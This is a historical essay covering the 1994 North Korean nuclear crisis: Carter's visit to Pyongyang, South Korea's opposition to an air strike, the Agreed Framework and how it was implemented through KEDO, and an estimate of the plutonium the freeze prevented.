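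The American draft began with mild sanctions (an arms embargo and a halt to technical cooperation) and left more damaging measures, on money and perhaps oil, for later stages. It needed nine votes in the Security Council, and either China or Russia could veto it.

China was the bigger obstacle. It supplied much of North Korea's food and fuel, but Wampler's documents show that State Department officials already doubted in December 1991 that Beijing would take any step it thought might threaten the regime's survival. At the Harvard panel, Ashton Carter said that China could strangle North Korea if it chose, but would then have 22 million refugees on its border. He was talking about 2003, but the fear of a collapse applied at least as much in 1994. Chinese officials publicly opposed sanctions and called for dialogue, but according to Oberdorfer, they privately warned Pyongyang that China might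 not be able to block a resolution. If he is right, North Korea had a reason to compromise in June apart from the threat of an air strike.

Russia had less influence in Pyongyang and wanted a bigger role. Since March its diplomats had been proposing an international conference on Korea, which they wanted to try before the Council imposed sanctions. On 3 June, Clinton telephoned President Boris Yeltsin to tell him that the United States was pursuing sanctions, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on the President's Telephone Conversations* (1994). He spoke the same day to Kim Young-sam, who was in Moscow. Russia did not threaten a veto but had not promised to vote for sanctions.

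Japan had no veto, but it could have hurt North Korea directly by cutting off the large sums that Koreans living in Japan sent home every year. The Japanese government said it would support sanctions, though stopping the money would have meant a confrontation with a well-organized community inside Japan. The prime minister, Tsutomu Hata, led a minority coalition that fell before the end of June. Japan was also a target because it hosted the air and naval bases that any war in Korea would depend on. Clinton met Hata's successor, Tomiichi Murayama, in July and then told Kim that Murayama had promised to keep Japan's policy unchanged.

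Clinton met his advisers in the Cabinet Room on 16 June, and Perry presented three options for sending more forces. As Oberdorfer describes them, the smallest would have sent around 2,000 troops, mostly logistics and support staff to prepare for a larger force. The second would have sent about 10,000, with combat aircraft and a second aircraft carrier group. The third would have sent tens of thousands of soldiers and marines. Each was meant to prepare for a war that North Korea might start, and none included a strike on Yongbyon.

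More troops would have made South Korea safer once they were in place, but the danger was that North Korea would attack while they were arriving. Beginning in 1990, the United States had spent nearly six months moving half a million troops to Saudi Arabia while Iraq did nothing to stop it, and then it attacked Iraq. North Korean officers had learned from this. Oberdorfer reports that one of them told an American officer at Panmunjom that spring that North Korea would not allow a buildup. The smallest reinforcement option limited this danger but added little protection, while the largest would have taken longest to arrive and given North Korea the most reason to attack first.

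Evacuating civilians raised the same problem. Tens of thousands of American civilians lived in South Korea, and evacuating them would have saved lives if war came. But it would also have signaled to North Korea that the Americans expected war, and it would have frightened the South Koreans, who had nowhere to go. James Laney, the American ambassador, and General Luck agreed in mid-June to prepare an evacuation without waiting for Washington, according to Oberdorfer, and Laney told his visiting daughter and her children to leave. Meanwhile, the South Korean government was calling civil defense drills. These steps did not amount to a decision to fight, but they could have looked like one to North Korea.

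### South Korea's refusal

South Korea's leaders shared the American wish to stop the North's program, but a war would be fought in their own country. When Defense Secretary Perry met Rhee in April, Rhee agreed with him about deterrence but warned, "If there is another war, the country will be totally wiped out." By Rhee's count, the Korean War had caused two million casualties and separated ten million people from their families. He said a new war would be a hundred times worse and that everything the country had built since the 1950s would be "turned into ashes." He was exaggerating the scale to make clear that his government would not choose war.

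Kim Young-sam publicly supported sanctions, and his foreign minister, Han Sung-joo, went to Beijing that June to argue for them, but Kim opposed an American attack. 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)*, an essay that draws on Korean memoirs, describes how Kim learned in June of the plan to strike Yongbyon, summoned Ambassador Laney to the presidential residence, and pleaded with him to stop it. Kim then told Clinton that war would kill countless people and collapse the economy, and said he "would be committing a sin before history and the Korean people." In his memoir, quoted in The Japan Times' *Thank Kim Young-sam for preserving the peace* (2015), Kim recalls warning Clinton that air strikes would immediately bring North Korean fire down on South Korea's cities.

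At a news conference after he left office, Kim also recalled telling Clinton that no South Korean troops would back up an American attack, Fox News reported. If he did say this to Clinton, it was his strongest argument, because the allied war plan depended on the South Korean army, which would have done most of the fighting and suffered most of the deaths. An American general then held operational control of South Korea's forces even in peacetime, but he could not have taken them to war if Kim had forbidden it.

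Kim went further and claimed to have stopped an imminent strike, but his account changed over time. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 May 2000* (2000) summarizes a May 2000 interview in which he told a Seoul newspaper that his last-minute call to Clinton in June 1994 had prevented the attack, with an American carrier already close enough to launch it. At the news conference he said that Clinton had called the bombing imminent and was moving one carrier and seven cruisers and destroyers up the coast. *US Planned Attack on Yongbyon in 1994* (Na, 2009) reports that by April 2009 he was telling a radio audience that two carriers and 33 destroyers had been waiting for the order, though 33 would have been most of the destroyers in the US Navy.

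The American records neither support nor refute Kim's story. The Clinton Presidential Library file contains only one conversation between the two presidents from June 1994, held on 22 June, after Jimmy Carter had returned from Pyongyang. They discussed North Korea's offer of a freeze, and Kim thanked Clinton warmly for calling. Neither mentioned a strike, a threat of one, or an argument between them. But the file has no record of their 3 June call, which the White House announced at the time, so other calls may be missing too. An argument on 3 June would fit badly with Kim's story, because Perry did not review the strike plan with his commanders until 14 June, and the White House was still discussing reinforcements on 16 June.

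Whatever Clinton said on the telephone, no American participant has described an order to strike that Kim could have stopped. Most likely, Kim heard about the plan, or about the preparations to evacuate civilians, concluded that bombing was days away, and protested as strongly as he could. Over the years, his account changed from protesting a possible attack to preventing an actual one. But he did protest, and Washington could not have missed it. Any American who wanted a strike would have had to plan on carrying it out against the wishes of South Korea, the country that would suffer the retaliation.

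Kim also distrusted a negotiated deal. In a call on 16 August, after American and North Korean negotiators had announced the outline of one, he told Clinton that North Korea's commitments were unreliable and listed promises it had broken. He wanted neither a war nor an agreement that depended on Pyongyang's word, but he never told Clinton in these conversations what else would have removed the plutonium.

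According to 38 North, which cites an American diplomatic cable released by WikiLeaks, Kim privately told a US diplomat 14 years after the crisis that a strike that left the peninsula "nuclear-free" would have been better for everyone. By then North Korea had tested a bomb. About a year after that conversation, he was on the radio again, taking credit for preventing the strike.

Kim's private regret also deserves some skepticism. He was comparing the actual North Korea of 2008, which had nuclear weapons and had not gone to war, with an imagined 1994 in which a strike destroyed the program and the artillery near Seoul did not fire. A strike could not have reached any plutonium that North Korea had already separated, and in June 1994 Kim himself had been certain that the artillery would fire.

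## Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang, June 1994

American diplomats had negotiated for a year with Kang Sok Ju, North Korea's first vice foreign minister, but had no direct way to reach Kim Il Sung, the 82-year-old who had ruled the country since its founding. Jimmy Carter did, because Kim had been inviting the former president to Pyongyang since 1991. The State Department had twice talked Carter out of going, according to press reports that Senator Alfonse D'Amato (1994) attached to *President Clinton's Korea Policy*, a speech attacking the visit.

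### A private citizen with a list of demands

At the start of June, about an hour before Clinton left for the D-Day anniversary in Normandy, Carter telephoned to say that he was worried about the crisis. Clinton agreed to have him briefed, and Gallucci went to Carter's home in Georgia on Sunday 5 June. The next day North Korea confirmed that the invitation came from Kim himself, and Carter called Vice President Al Gore. In his report on the trip, in a file from the Clinton Library (2026), Carter wrote that he told Gore of his "strong inclination to accept." In an interview for Frontline, *Jimmy Carter* (2003), he recalled that he first wrote to Clinton that he had decided to go, and that Gore persuaded him to soften the wording. The change allowed Clinton to give permission for a trip Carter meant to make anyway.

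Clinton's advisers disagreed about whether to stop Carter from going. Clinton says in his memoir, quoted in *The 1994 North Korea Crisis* (Carpenter, 2017), that he told Carter he "had no objection," provided Carter passed on a list of American demands. Carter wrote out his talking points and read them to Gallucci, who suggested no changes. Carter later reminded Clinton that he had gone with "no instructions, authority, or insight into strategy or diplomacy."

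Carter's status was ambiguous. He could not commit the U.S. government, but it had briefed him, and a State Department interpreter accompanied him. Clinton could disown whatever Carter said, but Kim Il Sung could still receive him as something close to an American envoy.

### The talks with Kim

Carter left home on 12 June and stopped first in Seoul, where Kim Young-sam and his advisers seemed uneasy about the trip. On 15 June he and his wife, Rosalynn, crossed the demilitarized zone into North Korea. He said in 2003 that he had insisted on this route to test Kim Il-sung's sincerity, because North Korea made even the UN secretary-general travel through Beijing.

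Carter's first meeting, with Foreign Minister Kim Yong Nam, went badly. North Korea wanted a third round of high-level talks with the United States, following those in New York and Geneva in 1993, before it would do anything else. Carter woke at three the next morning and decided to send his aide Marion Creekmore to the border with a message asking Clinton for permission to propose the talks. He told Creekmore not to send it until Carter had met Kim Il Sung.

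Kim received Carter on the morning of 16 June and accepted his proposals. He agreed to freeze the nuclear program while talks continued, and to consider a permanent freeze if North Korea could replace its reactors with light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material. He asked for American support in acquiring them and a guarantee against nuclear attack. Carter called Creekmore back before he had sent the message.

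The interpreter thought Kim's staff had not properly told Kim about the expulsion of the IAEA's inspectors. That afternoon, Kang told Carter that the government had decided to expel them in response to American talk of sanctions. Several times Kang departed from what Kim had promised. Each time, Carter asked whether Kang had a different policy from his "Great Leader," and Kang backed down.

Much of Kim's offer was old. In Frontline's *Robert Gallucci* (2003), Gallucci recalled that Kang had raised the exchange of reactors in July 1993, though others dispute whose idea it was. Washington had then spent about a year working out who would pay. The freeze and the continued inspections were new, but Kim was partly offering to cancel a threat his government had announced the week before. He also gave up little at first by promising not to reprocess, because American and South Korean officials believed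 the fuel rods would be too radioactive to handle for at least another month or two.

### The call and the broadcast

Carter telephoned the White House that evening, which was the morning of 16 June in Washington. Clinton and his advisers were in the Cabinet Room discussing reinforcements for South Korea. According to PBS's *20 years later commemorating war averted*, everyone assumed Carter wanted the president, but he asked for Gallucci, who thought his career was ending.

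Gallucci took the call in a side room. Carter described the offer and said he was about to explain it on CNN. Carter wrote in his trip report that Gallucci did not object. Gallucci remembered that the news made some people in the Cabinet Room unhappy, because Carter was "to some degree, boxing in the sitting president."

Mike Chinoy, CNN's Beijing bureau chief, was in Pyongyang with the only foreign news crew allowed to accompany Carter. The crew helped Carter reach the network by telephone. Carter announced that the inspectors could stay as long as both sides were making "good faith efforts" to end the crisis, and he urged Clinton to open talks and pull back from sanctions. Clinton's advisers gathered around a television to watch. Carter told Frontline that he wanted Kim's promises on the record so that they would be harder to break. He did not quite deny the interviewer's suggestion that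 he had meant to box in both governments.

The administration responded by asking for more than Kim had promised. His promise, as Carter relayed it, covered reprocessing, but North Korea could still make new plutonium if it refueled the empty reactor. Clinton's advisers decided that the reactor must stay empty during the talks. Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, gave Carter the American terms by telephone, on a line that both men knew the North Koreans could tap. An American official said Carter "wanted to see more give in our position." Secretary of State Christopher meanwhile woke several Asian foreign ministers to agree on a response.

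Carter understood by 5:30 a.m. in Pyongyang that Washington accepted his terms. About twenty minutes later, at 4:52 p.m. in Washington, Gallucci began reading the official reply to reporters, according to the American Presidency Project's *Press Briefing by Assistant Secretary of State for Political and Military Affairs* (1994). In it, the United States welcomed the signs that North Korea wanted a solution and said it was still consulting on sanctions.

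### What Carter said about sanctions

Later on the morning of 17 June, Carter joined Kim on his yacht for a trip down the river to the sea. With a CNN camera running, he told Kim that the United States had "stopped the sanctions activity in the United Nations." This was false, and Lake had said the opposite in a statement a few hours earlier. Within hours Clinton told reporters in Chicago that his position had not changed. Carter also announced that Washington had provisionally agreed to high-level talks, without mentioning the conditions.

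On 19 June Carter apologized for the confusion and said he had been giving a personal view. In his trip report, he wrote that he had told Kim that, in his opinion, carrying out their agreement would stop or suspend the sanctions effort. He may well have said that too, since CNN recorded only a short exchange, but in the recorded sentence he stated a decision by the American government. Chinoy thought Carter might have misspoken, or might have deliberately exceeded his brief to win more from Kim. Either is possible, since Carter had been on the telephone for much of the night and had opposed the sanctions before he left home.

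His other assurances were closer to existing policy. He told Kim that there were no American nuclear weapons in South Korea and that he understood Washington wanted North Korea to have light-water reactors.

On the yacht, Kim Il Sung also offered to meet Kim Young-sam without preconditions and proposed that each Korea cut its army to 100,000 men, with American forces shrinking in proportion. After his wife spoke up, he agreed to let joint teams search for the remains of American soldiers from the Korean War. Carter took the summit proposal to Seoul on 18 June, and Kim Young-sam accepted it at once. Lake told Clinton that the summit might prevent a serious split between Washington and the South Koreans, who felt they had a "distinctly junior role" in deciding their country's fate.

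### Getting it in writing

A draft of Lake's memorandum to Clinton, dated 18 June, says it was unclear whether North Korea would go along with "our best-light interpretation" of Kim's comments. The White House publicly stated what Kim's promise would have to mean and then asked North Korea to confirm it. Its press statement that day defined the freeze. While talks continued, North Korea would have to:

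- leave the reactor without new fuel;
- not reprocess the fuel rods it had just removed;
- let the IAEA keep its monitoring going without a break.

Carter had not delivered the first of these terms. He told reporters on 19 June that he had neglected to mention refueling, and called this an oversight. In 2003, however, he recalled putting Lake's additional demands to Kim the next day and getting his agreement. The earlier account is more credible because he gave it two days after the yacht trip and was admitting a mistake.

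Carter returned to Washington on 19 June, although the White House had urged him to go straight home. Lake and Gallucci received him, but no cabinet member came, and Clinton spoke to him by telephone from Camp David. Outside, Carter declared that "the crisis is over." Gallucci said only that there might be an opening. A day later, officials gave the Washington Post rough odds of 50 percent that there was a real opening, 35 percent that North Korea was stalling, and 15 percent that it had found it easier to make concessions to someone outside the U.S. government.

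Gallucci wrote to Kang on 20 June. Kang replied two days later that North Korea would neither refuel the reactor nor reprocess the rods, and that the inspectors and their equipment could stay. He limited these promises to the third round of talks and left everything afterwards to negotiation. He also rejected any combination of sanctions and dialogue. The Americans had suggested starting on 6 July, but he proposed 8 July because the flight connections were better. Clinton announced the talks on 22 June and suspended the sanctions effort, five days after Carter had said on the yacht that it had stopped.

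Washington had also dropped its demand that North Korea preserve the evidence of how much plutonium it had made in the past before high-level talks could take place. Michael Gordon of the New York Times pointed out the change in one of the articles that D'Amato reprinted. North Korea had already ruined the evidence in the reactor core, and its UN representative said that inspectors would never see the waste sites. Pentagon officials had argued earlier, without success, that limiting future plutonium mattered more than explaining the past. The June terms came close to their position, although the White House still wanted the talks to resolve the question of past production.

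The letters between Gallucci and Kang show that the official channel worked once Kim had decided what he wanted. Before that, Kang could only defend a policy that Kim may not have fully known about. The visit also gave both governments a way to retreat. Kim could make his concession to a former president rather than to a government threatening him with sanctions. Lake's talking points for Clinton's call to Carter included thanks for perhaps helping the North Koreans find "a diplomatic route out of the corner they got themselves into." Clinton could also return to talks he had ruled out and present this as a response to a North Korean move.

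### Did the visit prevent a war?

Many people close to the events thought Carter's visit had helped prevent a war. Danny Russel, then a diplomat at the American embassy in Seoul, told Chinoy that "Jimmy Carter saved us from that." Creekmore later wrote a book about the trip and argued that Carter had very likely averted a war, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Launch--A Moment of Crisis* (2006). Thomas Hubbard, who helped negotiate the Agreed Framework, said more cautiously in Young Gyo Kim's *Carter leaves complex legacy on Korean Peninsula* (2025) that the visit "lowered the chances of war."

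Hubbard's version fits the evidence best. Carter believed that war was imminent if the United Nations condemned North Korea, and he said in 2003 that Kim's advisers had told him they were planning for war. Kang had also warned Gallucci that sanctions would violate the 1953 armistice because the United Nations was a belligerent in the Korean War. But the Security Council was still weeks from a vote, and the American draft allowed another 30 days before its first, mild measures took effect. The most immediate danger was the decision on reinforcements that Clinton faced that morning, which Carter's call made less urgent.

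The same timetable weakens the charge that Carter threw away sanctions that were about to work. D'Amato accused him of causing the "abrupt collapse" of American policy. *Fixing Jimmy Carter's Mistakes* (Fisher 1994), a Heritage Foundation paper, argued that the danger remained and that Washington needed to regain the initiative. Eagleburger, the former secretary of state, said he wished Carter had stayed home. But the first sanctions would have hurt North Korea very little, and China had not agreed to anything stronger. The critics had a stronger case about the coalition. Washington had spent weeks persuading reluctant governments to support sanctions, and Carter told the world that it had given up on them. An American official in Seoul thought the government could turn the sanctions "back on fairly quickly," but nobody tested this.

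Perry credited pressure for Kim's offer and called the administration's approach "coercive diplomacy," meaning negotiation backed by a threat of force. The United States had already sent Patriot anti-missile batteries to South Korea, and Perry had publicly refused to rule out a strike. Carter said the North Koreans feared a precision attack on the reactor. But the three reinforcement options that Perry presented on 16 June cannot have influenced Kim, because Kim had made his offer to Carter the previous evening, Washington time.

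Earlier threats may have affected Kim, but the evidence conflicts. He had wanted Carter to visit for three years and had sought a similar bargain for a year, which suggests that he would have dealt without the buildup. Kang blamed sanctions talk for the decision to expel the inspectors, so pressure may have worsened the crisis before it helped to end it. Carter reported that sanctions mattered to the North Koreans only as an insult, but he tended to describe the country generously, telling reporters that Pyongyang's shops reminded him of the Wal-Mart in Americus, Georgia. China's reported private warning about sanctions may also have influenced Kim. Without North Korean records, nobody can say how much each of these factors mattered.

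The administration was grateful to Carter but did not want him to repeat the visit. When he considered another trip that autumn, Christopher left little doubt that Carter should stay out of the nuclear issue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Worries Carter May Imperil N. Korea Talks*.

### Kim Il Sung's death

Carter had won his promises from Kim Il Sung, the only man who could make them. Kim died of a heart attack at 2 a.m. Korean time on 8 July, and North Korea announced his death at noon the next day, according to the Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Urgent Diplomacy Over 'North Korea Kim Il-sung's Death'*. Gallucci and Kang began the third round of talks in Geneva on 8 July, but the talks stopped after a single day.

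South Korean officials expected Kim Il Sung's son and successor, Kim Jong Il, to keep broadly to the same policy. According to a cable of 11 July published by the National Security Archive, some of them worried that American condolences would make Pyongyang respect Washington less. Officials in Seoul had also begun calling Carter "the angel of death," according to the cable. The summit between the two Koreas never took place, and North Korea denounced the South's government for its response to Kim Il Sung's death. State Department analysts thought Pyongyang was still holding back, because a worse quarrel with Seoul could hamper its talks with the Americans. Those talks resumed in Geneva on 5 August. Kang still led the North Korean side, and the fuel rods remained in the pool.

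## The Agreed Framework and its eight years in force

Gallucci and Kang signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994, eleven weeks after their talks resumed. It was a few pages long, and the two governments staged their promises so that each could stop if the other did. The IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994) is the copy the agency sent to all its members at Washington's request.

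### What each side promised

The *Agreed Framework*, as reproduced by the Atomic Archive, gave North Korea one month to freeze its "graphite-moderated reactors and related facilities" and required it to let IAEA inspectors monitor the freeze throughout. The freeze covered the working reactor and the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, the plant that made the reactor's fuel, and two larger reactors under construction. This stopped all of North Korea's known plutonium production, but North Korea did not have to destroy anything yet. It would finish dismantling these facilities only when it had new reactors to replace them.

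The 8,000 fuel rods stayed in their pool. The two governments agreed to find a safe way to store them while the new reactors were being built, and then to dispose of them without reprocessing in North Korea. In practice that meant shipping them abroad.

In return, the United States would organize a consortium to supply light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts by a target date of 2003. A light-water reactor also makes plutonium, but its fuel normally stays in the core long enough to build up isotopes that make a bomb harder to design. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1996) called this plutonium "much less useful" for weapons and added that operators must shut the reactor down to refuel it, which makes theft of fuel easier to detect. North Korea would also have had to buy enriched fuel abroad, so its suppliers could have cut it off.

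Until the first new reactor was ready, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil, a thick residue that burns in power-station boilers but cannot fuel tanks or aircraft. Deliveries would rise to 500,000 tons a year, which was generous compared with the electricity North Korea was giving up. A ton yields roughly 3.7 megawatt-hours, so 500,000 tons could replace about 210 megawatts of continuous generation. The three graphite reactors would have had a combined capacity of 255 megawatts, but two were not yet built, and about 12,000 tons a year would have replaced the output of the third.

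The two governments also promised to reduce barriers to trade and investment within three months, to open liaison offices in each other's capitals, and eventually to exchange ambassadors. The United States would give North Korea formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons. North Korea would resume talks with the South and carry out the 1992 declaration in which both Koreas had renounced reprocessing and enrichment.

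North Korea would stay in the NPT, but it did not have to open the two suspected waste sites that Blix had demanded to see in 1993. It had to satisfy the IAEA about its past plutonium production only after a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, and before the key nuclear components arrived. The negotiators avoided the phrase "special inspections" and referred instead to whatever steps the agency might consider necessary. The wait was technically tolerable, because reprocessing waste stays radioactive for generations and is hard to move without leaving traces, but it was harder to defend politically, since the inspections had been the original cause of the crisis.

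| When | North Korea owed | The United States and its partners owed |
|---|---|---|
| By 21 November 1994 | A freeze under IAEA monitoring | |
| By 21 January 1995 | Lower barriers to trade and investment | The first oil, and lower barriers to trade and investment |
| By April 1995 | | Best efforts to conclude a reactor supply contract |
| Once the supply contract was signed | Ordinary inspections of sites outside the freeze | Construction of the reactors |
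| Each year until the first reactor was complete | A continued freeze, with no reprocessing | 150,000 tons of oil in the first year, then 500,000 |
| After a significant portion of the reactor project was complete | A full account of past plutonium | Key nuclear components, after that account |
| On completion (target 2003) | Dismantlement of the graphite reactors and related plants | Two working reactors |
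| No fixed date | Talks with South Korea | Assurances against nuclear attack |
| No fixed date | A liaison office, then an embassy | A liaison office, then an embassy |

The freeze took effect within a month, but North Korea was to wait about nine years for its reactors. In the meantime it kept its spent fuel rods and did not have to disclose how much plutonium it had already produced, which gave it some security if the United States did not deliver.

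### A president's promise and a new Congress

Clinton did not submit the Agreed Framework to the Senate, where a treaty would have needed a two-thirds majority. It was a political commitment that neither government could enforce in court. North Korea wanted something firmer, and in *Letter of Assurances in Connection with the Agreed Framework*, Clinton (1994) personally promised Kim Jong Il that he would use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil. If either failed to arrive through no fault of North Korea's, he would provide it from the United States, "subject to the approval of the U.S. Congress."

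Nineteen days after Clinton signed the letter, the Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in forty years. Many of them saw the deal as appeasement. Stephen Bosworth, the first head of the consortium that had to carry it out, later called it "a political orphan within two weeks after its signature." The new majority never voted the agreement down, but it would not pay for the reactors, and the administration had to take the money for the first oil shipment from a Defense Department emergency fund. From 1998 Congress also made the president certify progress in nuclear and missile talks before he could release money, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*.

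The consortium was the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization, or KEDO, which the United States, South Korea and Japan founded on 9 March 1995. The European Union joined its board in 1997. South Korea agreed to cover 70 percent of the cost of the reactors, then estimated at $4.6 billion, and Japan promised $1 billion. Both paid mostly through loans to KEDO. North Korea was supposed to repay KEDO for the reactors over twenty years, without interest, starting three years after their completion.

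The United States took responsibility for the oil. Warren Christopher told Congress in 1995 that he expected the United States to contribute $20 million to $30 million a year, assuming other countries would pay the rest. American diplomats then approached 37 governments. By December 2001 Greece had given a total of $25,000 and Hungary $10,000, according to KEDO's annual report (2002). American payments rose from $25 million in 1997 to $50 million in 1998 and $74.9 million in 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008).

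By the end of 2004 South Korea had contributed $1.36 billion to KEDO, Japan $481 million, the United States $405 million and the European Union $121 million. The United States had paid for more than three-quarters of the oil.

### What was delivered

The freeze took effect on schedule. The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon throughout, and the reactor and the reprocessing plant stayed shut. American technicians sealed the fuel rods in canisters, which the IAEA then put under its own seals. This dealt with the risk of corrosion, which was North Korea's one good technical argument for reprocessing. By July 1998 the canning was 95 percent complete and had cost the United States about $27 million.

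Those figures come from Rust Deming, a senior State Department official, who testified that month at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, published as *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998). Deming said that North Korea was always "testing the edges" of the agreement but had committed no fundamental violation. He was defending his department's policy, but he said that the inspectors on the site, who were not American, had reported no major problems.

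The senators had called Deming in because KEDO could not pay for the oil. It had delivered 152,000 of the 500,000 tons due by 20 October, with fourteen weeks left. Craig Thomas, the Republican who chaired the hearing, put its debts at $47 million, while Deming put them at $38 million. In May North Korea's foreign ministry had threatened "unpredictably serious" consequences, and North Korean workers had begun maintenance at the reprocessing plant. The agreement allowed maintenance, and inspectors supervised it, but the timing made it a fairly clear warning.

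Thomas said that Congress had appropriated every dollar the administration requested for oil, which complicates the usual explanation that a hostile Congress underfunded the program. Deming conceded that the department had been "overly optimistic" about other donors. Thomas suspected that officials had asked for too little because they feared the reaction to an honest figure. Both branches therefore share the blame. Thomas nevertheless supported the agreement as the best that the parties could have reached.

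Overall, the oil arrived late but almost in full. KEDO was due to have delivered 3.15 million tons to North Korea by October 2001. It had delivered 3.10 million by the end of December and shipped the remaining 46,000 or so by February 2002. By then the delays did little physical harm, since North Korea burned about 453,000 tons in 2001 and never had less than 198,000 tons in storage, enough for five months. It had more reason to complain in 1998, when deliveries were much further behind.

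KEDO also tried to check where the oil went. It installed flow meters at seven power stations and collected data from the control room of a small generating plant. Fluctuating current and coal dust damaged the equipment. When a meter failed, KEDO accepted North Korea's figures if they looked plausible. KEDO admitted that the share of oil it had measured in 2001 was below acceptable levels.

Reactor construction fell much further behind schedule than the oil deliveries. North Korea first objected to a South Korean design, and in June 1995 negotiators described it as an advanced version of American technology. KEDO and North Korea concluded the supply contract on 15 December 1995, nearly eight months after the target date, according to a text released by the US Information Agency (USIA, 1995). Work at the site, Kumho on the east coast, began in August 1997, but the main construction contract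 took effect only in February 2000.

Two months later North Korea withdrew about half of its 185 workers from the site because the two sides could not agree on terms for their labor. The main contractor, South Korea's state power company, replaced them with about 430 workers from Uzbekistan and had to build housing for them. The company that had supplied the turbine generators for the South Korean model plant refused to take part. The contractors finished leveling the site on 31 August 2001, after moving 5.8 million cubic meters of rock and soil. By the end of that year, KEDO had spent about $745 million in loans, roughly 16 percent of the original estimate.

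The builders began pouring concrete for the first reactor in August 2002. A plant of this size usually takes at least five years from that point, so North Korea could not have expected electricity before 2007. The delay also postponed North Korea's largest obligation, which was to account for its past plutonium. The project never came close to the stage at which this was required, so the IAEA never got to the waste sites.

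Washington did least to ease sanctions. In January 1995 it allowed telephone links, credit-card use by American travelers and imports of magnesite, a mineral used to line furnaces, but left most of the trade embargo in place. The broader easing that Clinton announced in September 1999 took effect in June 2000. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States imported nothing from North Korea from 1993 to 1999 and $154,000 worth of goods in 2000. Tariffs on North Korean goods remained high, though the country also sold little to Japan and Europe, where it faced few barriers. Neither government opened its liaison office.

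North Korea valued the promise of normal relations highly, perhaps more than the oil, because an end to American hostility would have made the regime safer. American officials saw normal relations as a reward for progress on other disputes, such as missile sales and talks with Seoul. The agreement did make the exchange of ambassadors depend on such progress, but both sides had promised to reduce trade barriers within three months without that condition.

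### Kumchang-ri and the missile over Japan

In August 1998, newspapers reported that American intelligence agencies had found a large tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometers from Yongbyon. Analysts suspected that North Korea was building a hidden reactor or reprocessing plant there. If they were right, the freeze at Yongbyon would have meant much less, since the inspectors could watch only the sites on the list.

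Two weeks later, on 31 August, North Korea launched a long-range Taepo Dong missile over Japan. It said it had put a satellite into orbit, but no one else detected one. The Agreed Framework did not cover missiles, so the launch did not violate it. But Japan, which had promised $1 billion for the reactors, suspended its cooperation with KEDO for several weeks.

The tunnel took longer to resolve, as North Korea demanded $300 million for a visit and the Americans refused to pay cash. In March 1999 North Korea agreed to let the Americans in, and a team that inspected the site in May found an extensive but empty tunnel complex. The State Department concluded that it held no reactor or reprocessing plant, that its layout was unsuitable for a reactor like Yongbyon's, and that it was poorly designed for reprocessing. A second visit in May 2000 found nothing new. North Korea might have changed its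 plans after the newspaper reports, but the tunnels' layout made a nuclear purpose unlikely from the start.

The United States probably did compensate North Korea for the tunnel visit, but with food. US food aid rose from 200,000 tons in fiscal year 1998 to 695,000 in 1999, although officials denied any connection with the tunnel. North Korea did need the food, as it was recovering from a famine that by some estimates had killed one to two million people. But the timing of the increase gave it good reason to believe that it could get aid by arousing suspicion.

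### Perry's review

Under pressure from Congress, Clinton asked William Perry in November 1998 to review the whole policy. Perry, who had left the Defense Department in 1997, worked on it for eight months with Ashton Carter and officials from several agencies, and went to Pyongyang in May 1999. In *Review of United States Policy Toward North Korea* (1999), he reported that the Agreed Framework had verifiably stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon. He wrote that restarting the complex was still North Korea's "quickest and surest path" to nuclear weapons. He recommended adding to the agreement rather than replacing it, because it did not cover missiles or nuclear work at undeclared sites.

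He considered four other policies and rejected them all:

- **Continuing as before.** Perry thought this had served American interests but would not survive another missile launch, which could cost the agreement its support in Washington, Tokyo and Seoul.
- **Undermining the regime.** This would take longer than building weapons, and the allies would not support it.
- **Pressing for economic and political reform.** North Korea's leaders would see little difference between this and an attempt to overthrow them.
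- **Paying for restraint.** North Korea had offered to stop exporting missiles if the United States made up its lost earnings. Perry thought this would invite more blackmail, from North Korea and from others.

Perry, who had ordered the plan to bomb Yongbyon, did not list an air strike among the alternatives. He expected the allies to win a war quickly, but he also expected hundreds of thousands of people to die in it. Some American officials had reportedly accepted the reactor deal in 1994 because they thought North Korea would collapse before anyone had to finish the reactors. Perry found no sign that a collapse was near, and he advised Washington to base its policy on the existing regime rather than wait for it to fall.

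He proposed two paths instead. If North Korea agreed to end its nuclear weapons work and long-range missile program, the United States would lift sanctions in steps and establish normal relations. If it refused, the allies would contain it while trying to preserve the Agreed Framework. In September 1999 North Korea suspended long-range missile tests while the talks continued, and Clinton announced that he would ease sanctions. A senior North Korean general visited Washington in October 2000, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright went to Pyongyang later that month, but Clinton left office in January 2001 without a missile agreement.

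### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

Perry wrote that without the agreement North Korea could have produced enough plutonium for "a significant number" of weapons, but he gave no figure. The size of the reactors and the amount of spent fuel already in the pool allow a rough estimate, which compares the eight years of the freeze, from late 1994 to December 2002, with an unrestricted program over the same period.

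| Source of plutonium | Assumption | Plutonium | Bombs, at 5 kg each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel rods unloaded in 1994 | North Korea reprocesses all of them | 25–30 kg | 5–6 |
| Existing reactor | It restarts and makes 6 kg a year for eight years | 48 kg | 9–10 |
| 50-megawatt reactor | It starts in 1999, three years late, at half its planned output of 60 kg a year | 120 kg | 24 |
| Total | | About 195 kg | About 39 |

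Only the lower two sources, about 170 kilograms in all, represent plutonium that North Korea never made. The plutonium in the rods already existed, and the freeze only kept North Korea from separating it.

The figure for the 50-megawatt reactor is the weakest because North Korea had never finished a reactor that size. Without it, the total falls to about 75 kilograms, or 15 bombs. Some of the fuel would also still have been in the reactors or cooling in December 2002, so North Korea would have had less usable plutonium by then.

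The table leaves out the 200-megawatt reactor at Taechon, which in theory could have made another 240 kilograms of plutonium a year. North Korea would have needed a larger reprocessing plant to benefit much from it, because the Yongbyon plant, even at its full intended capacity, could have separated only about 90 kilograms a year from fuel like the 1994 rods.

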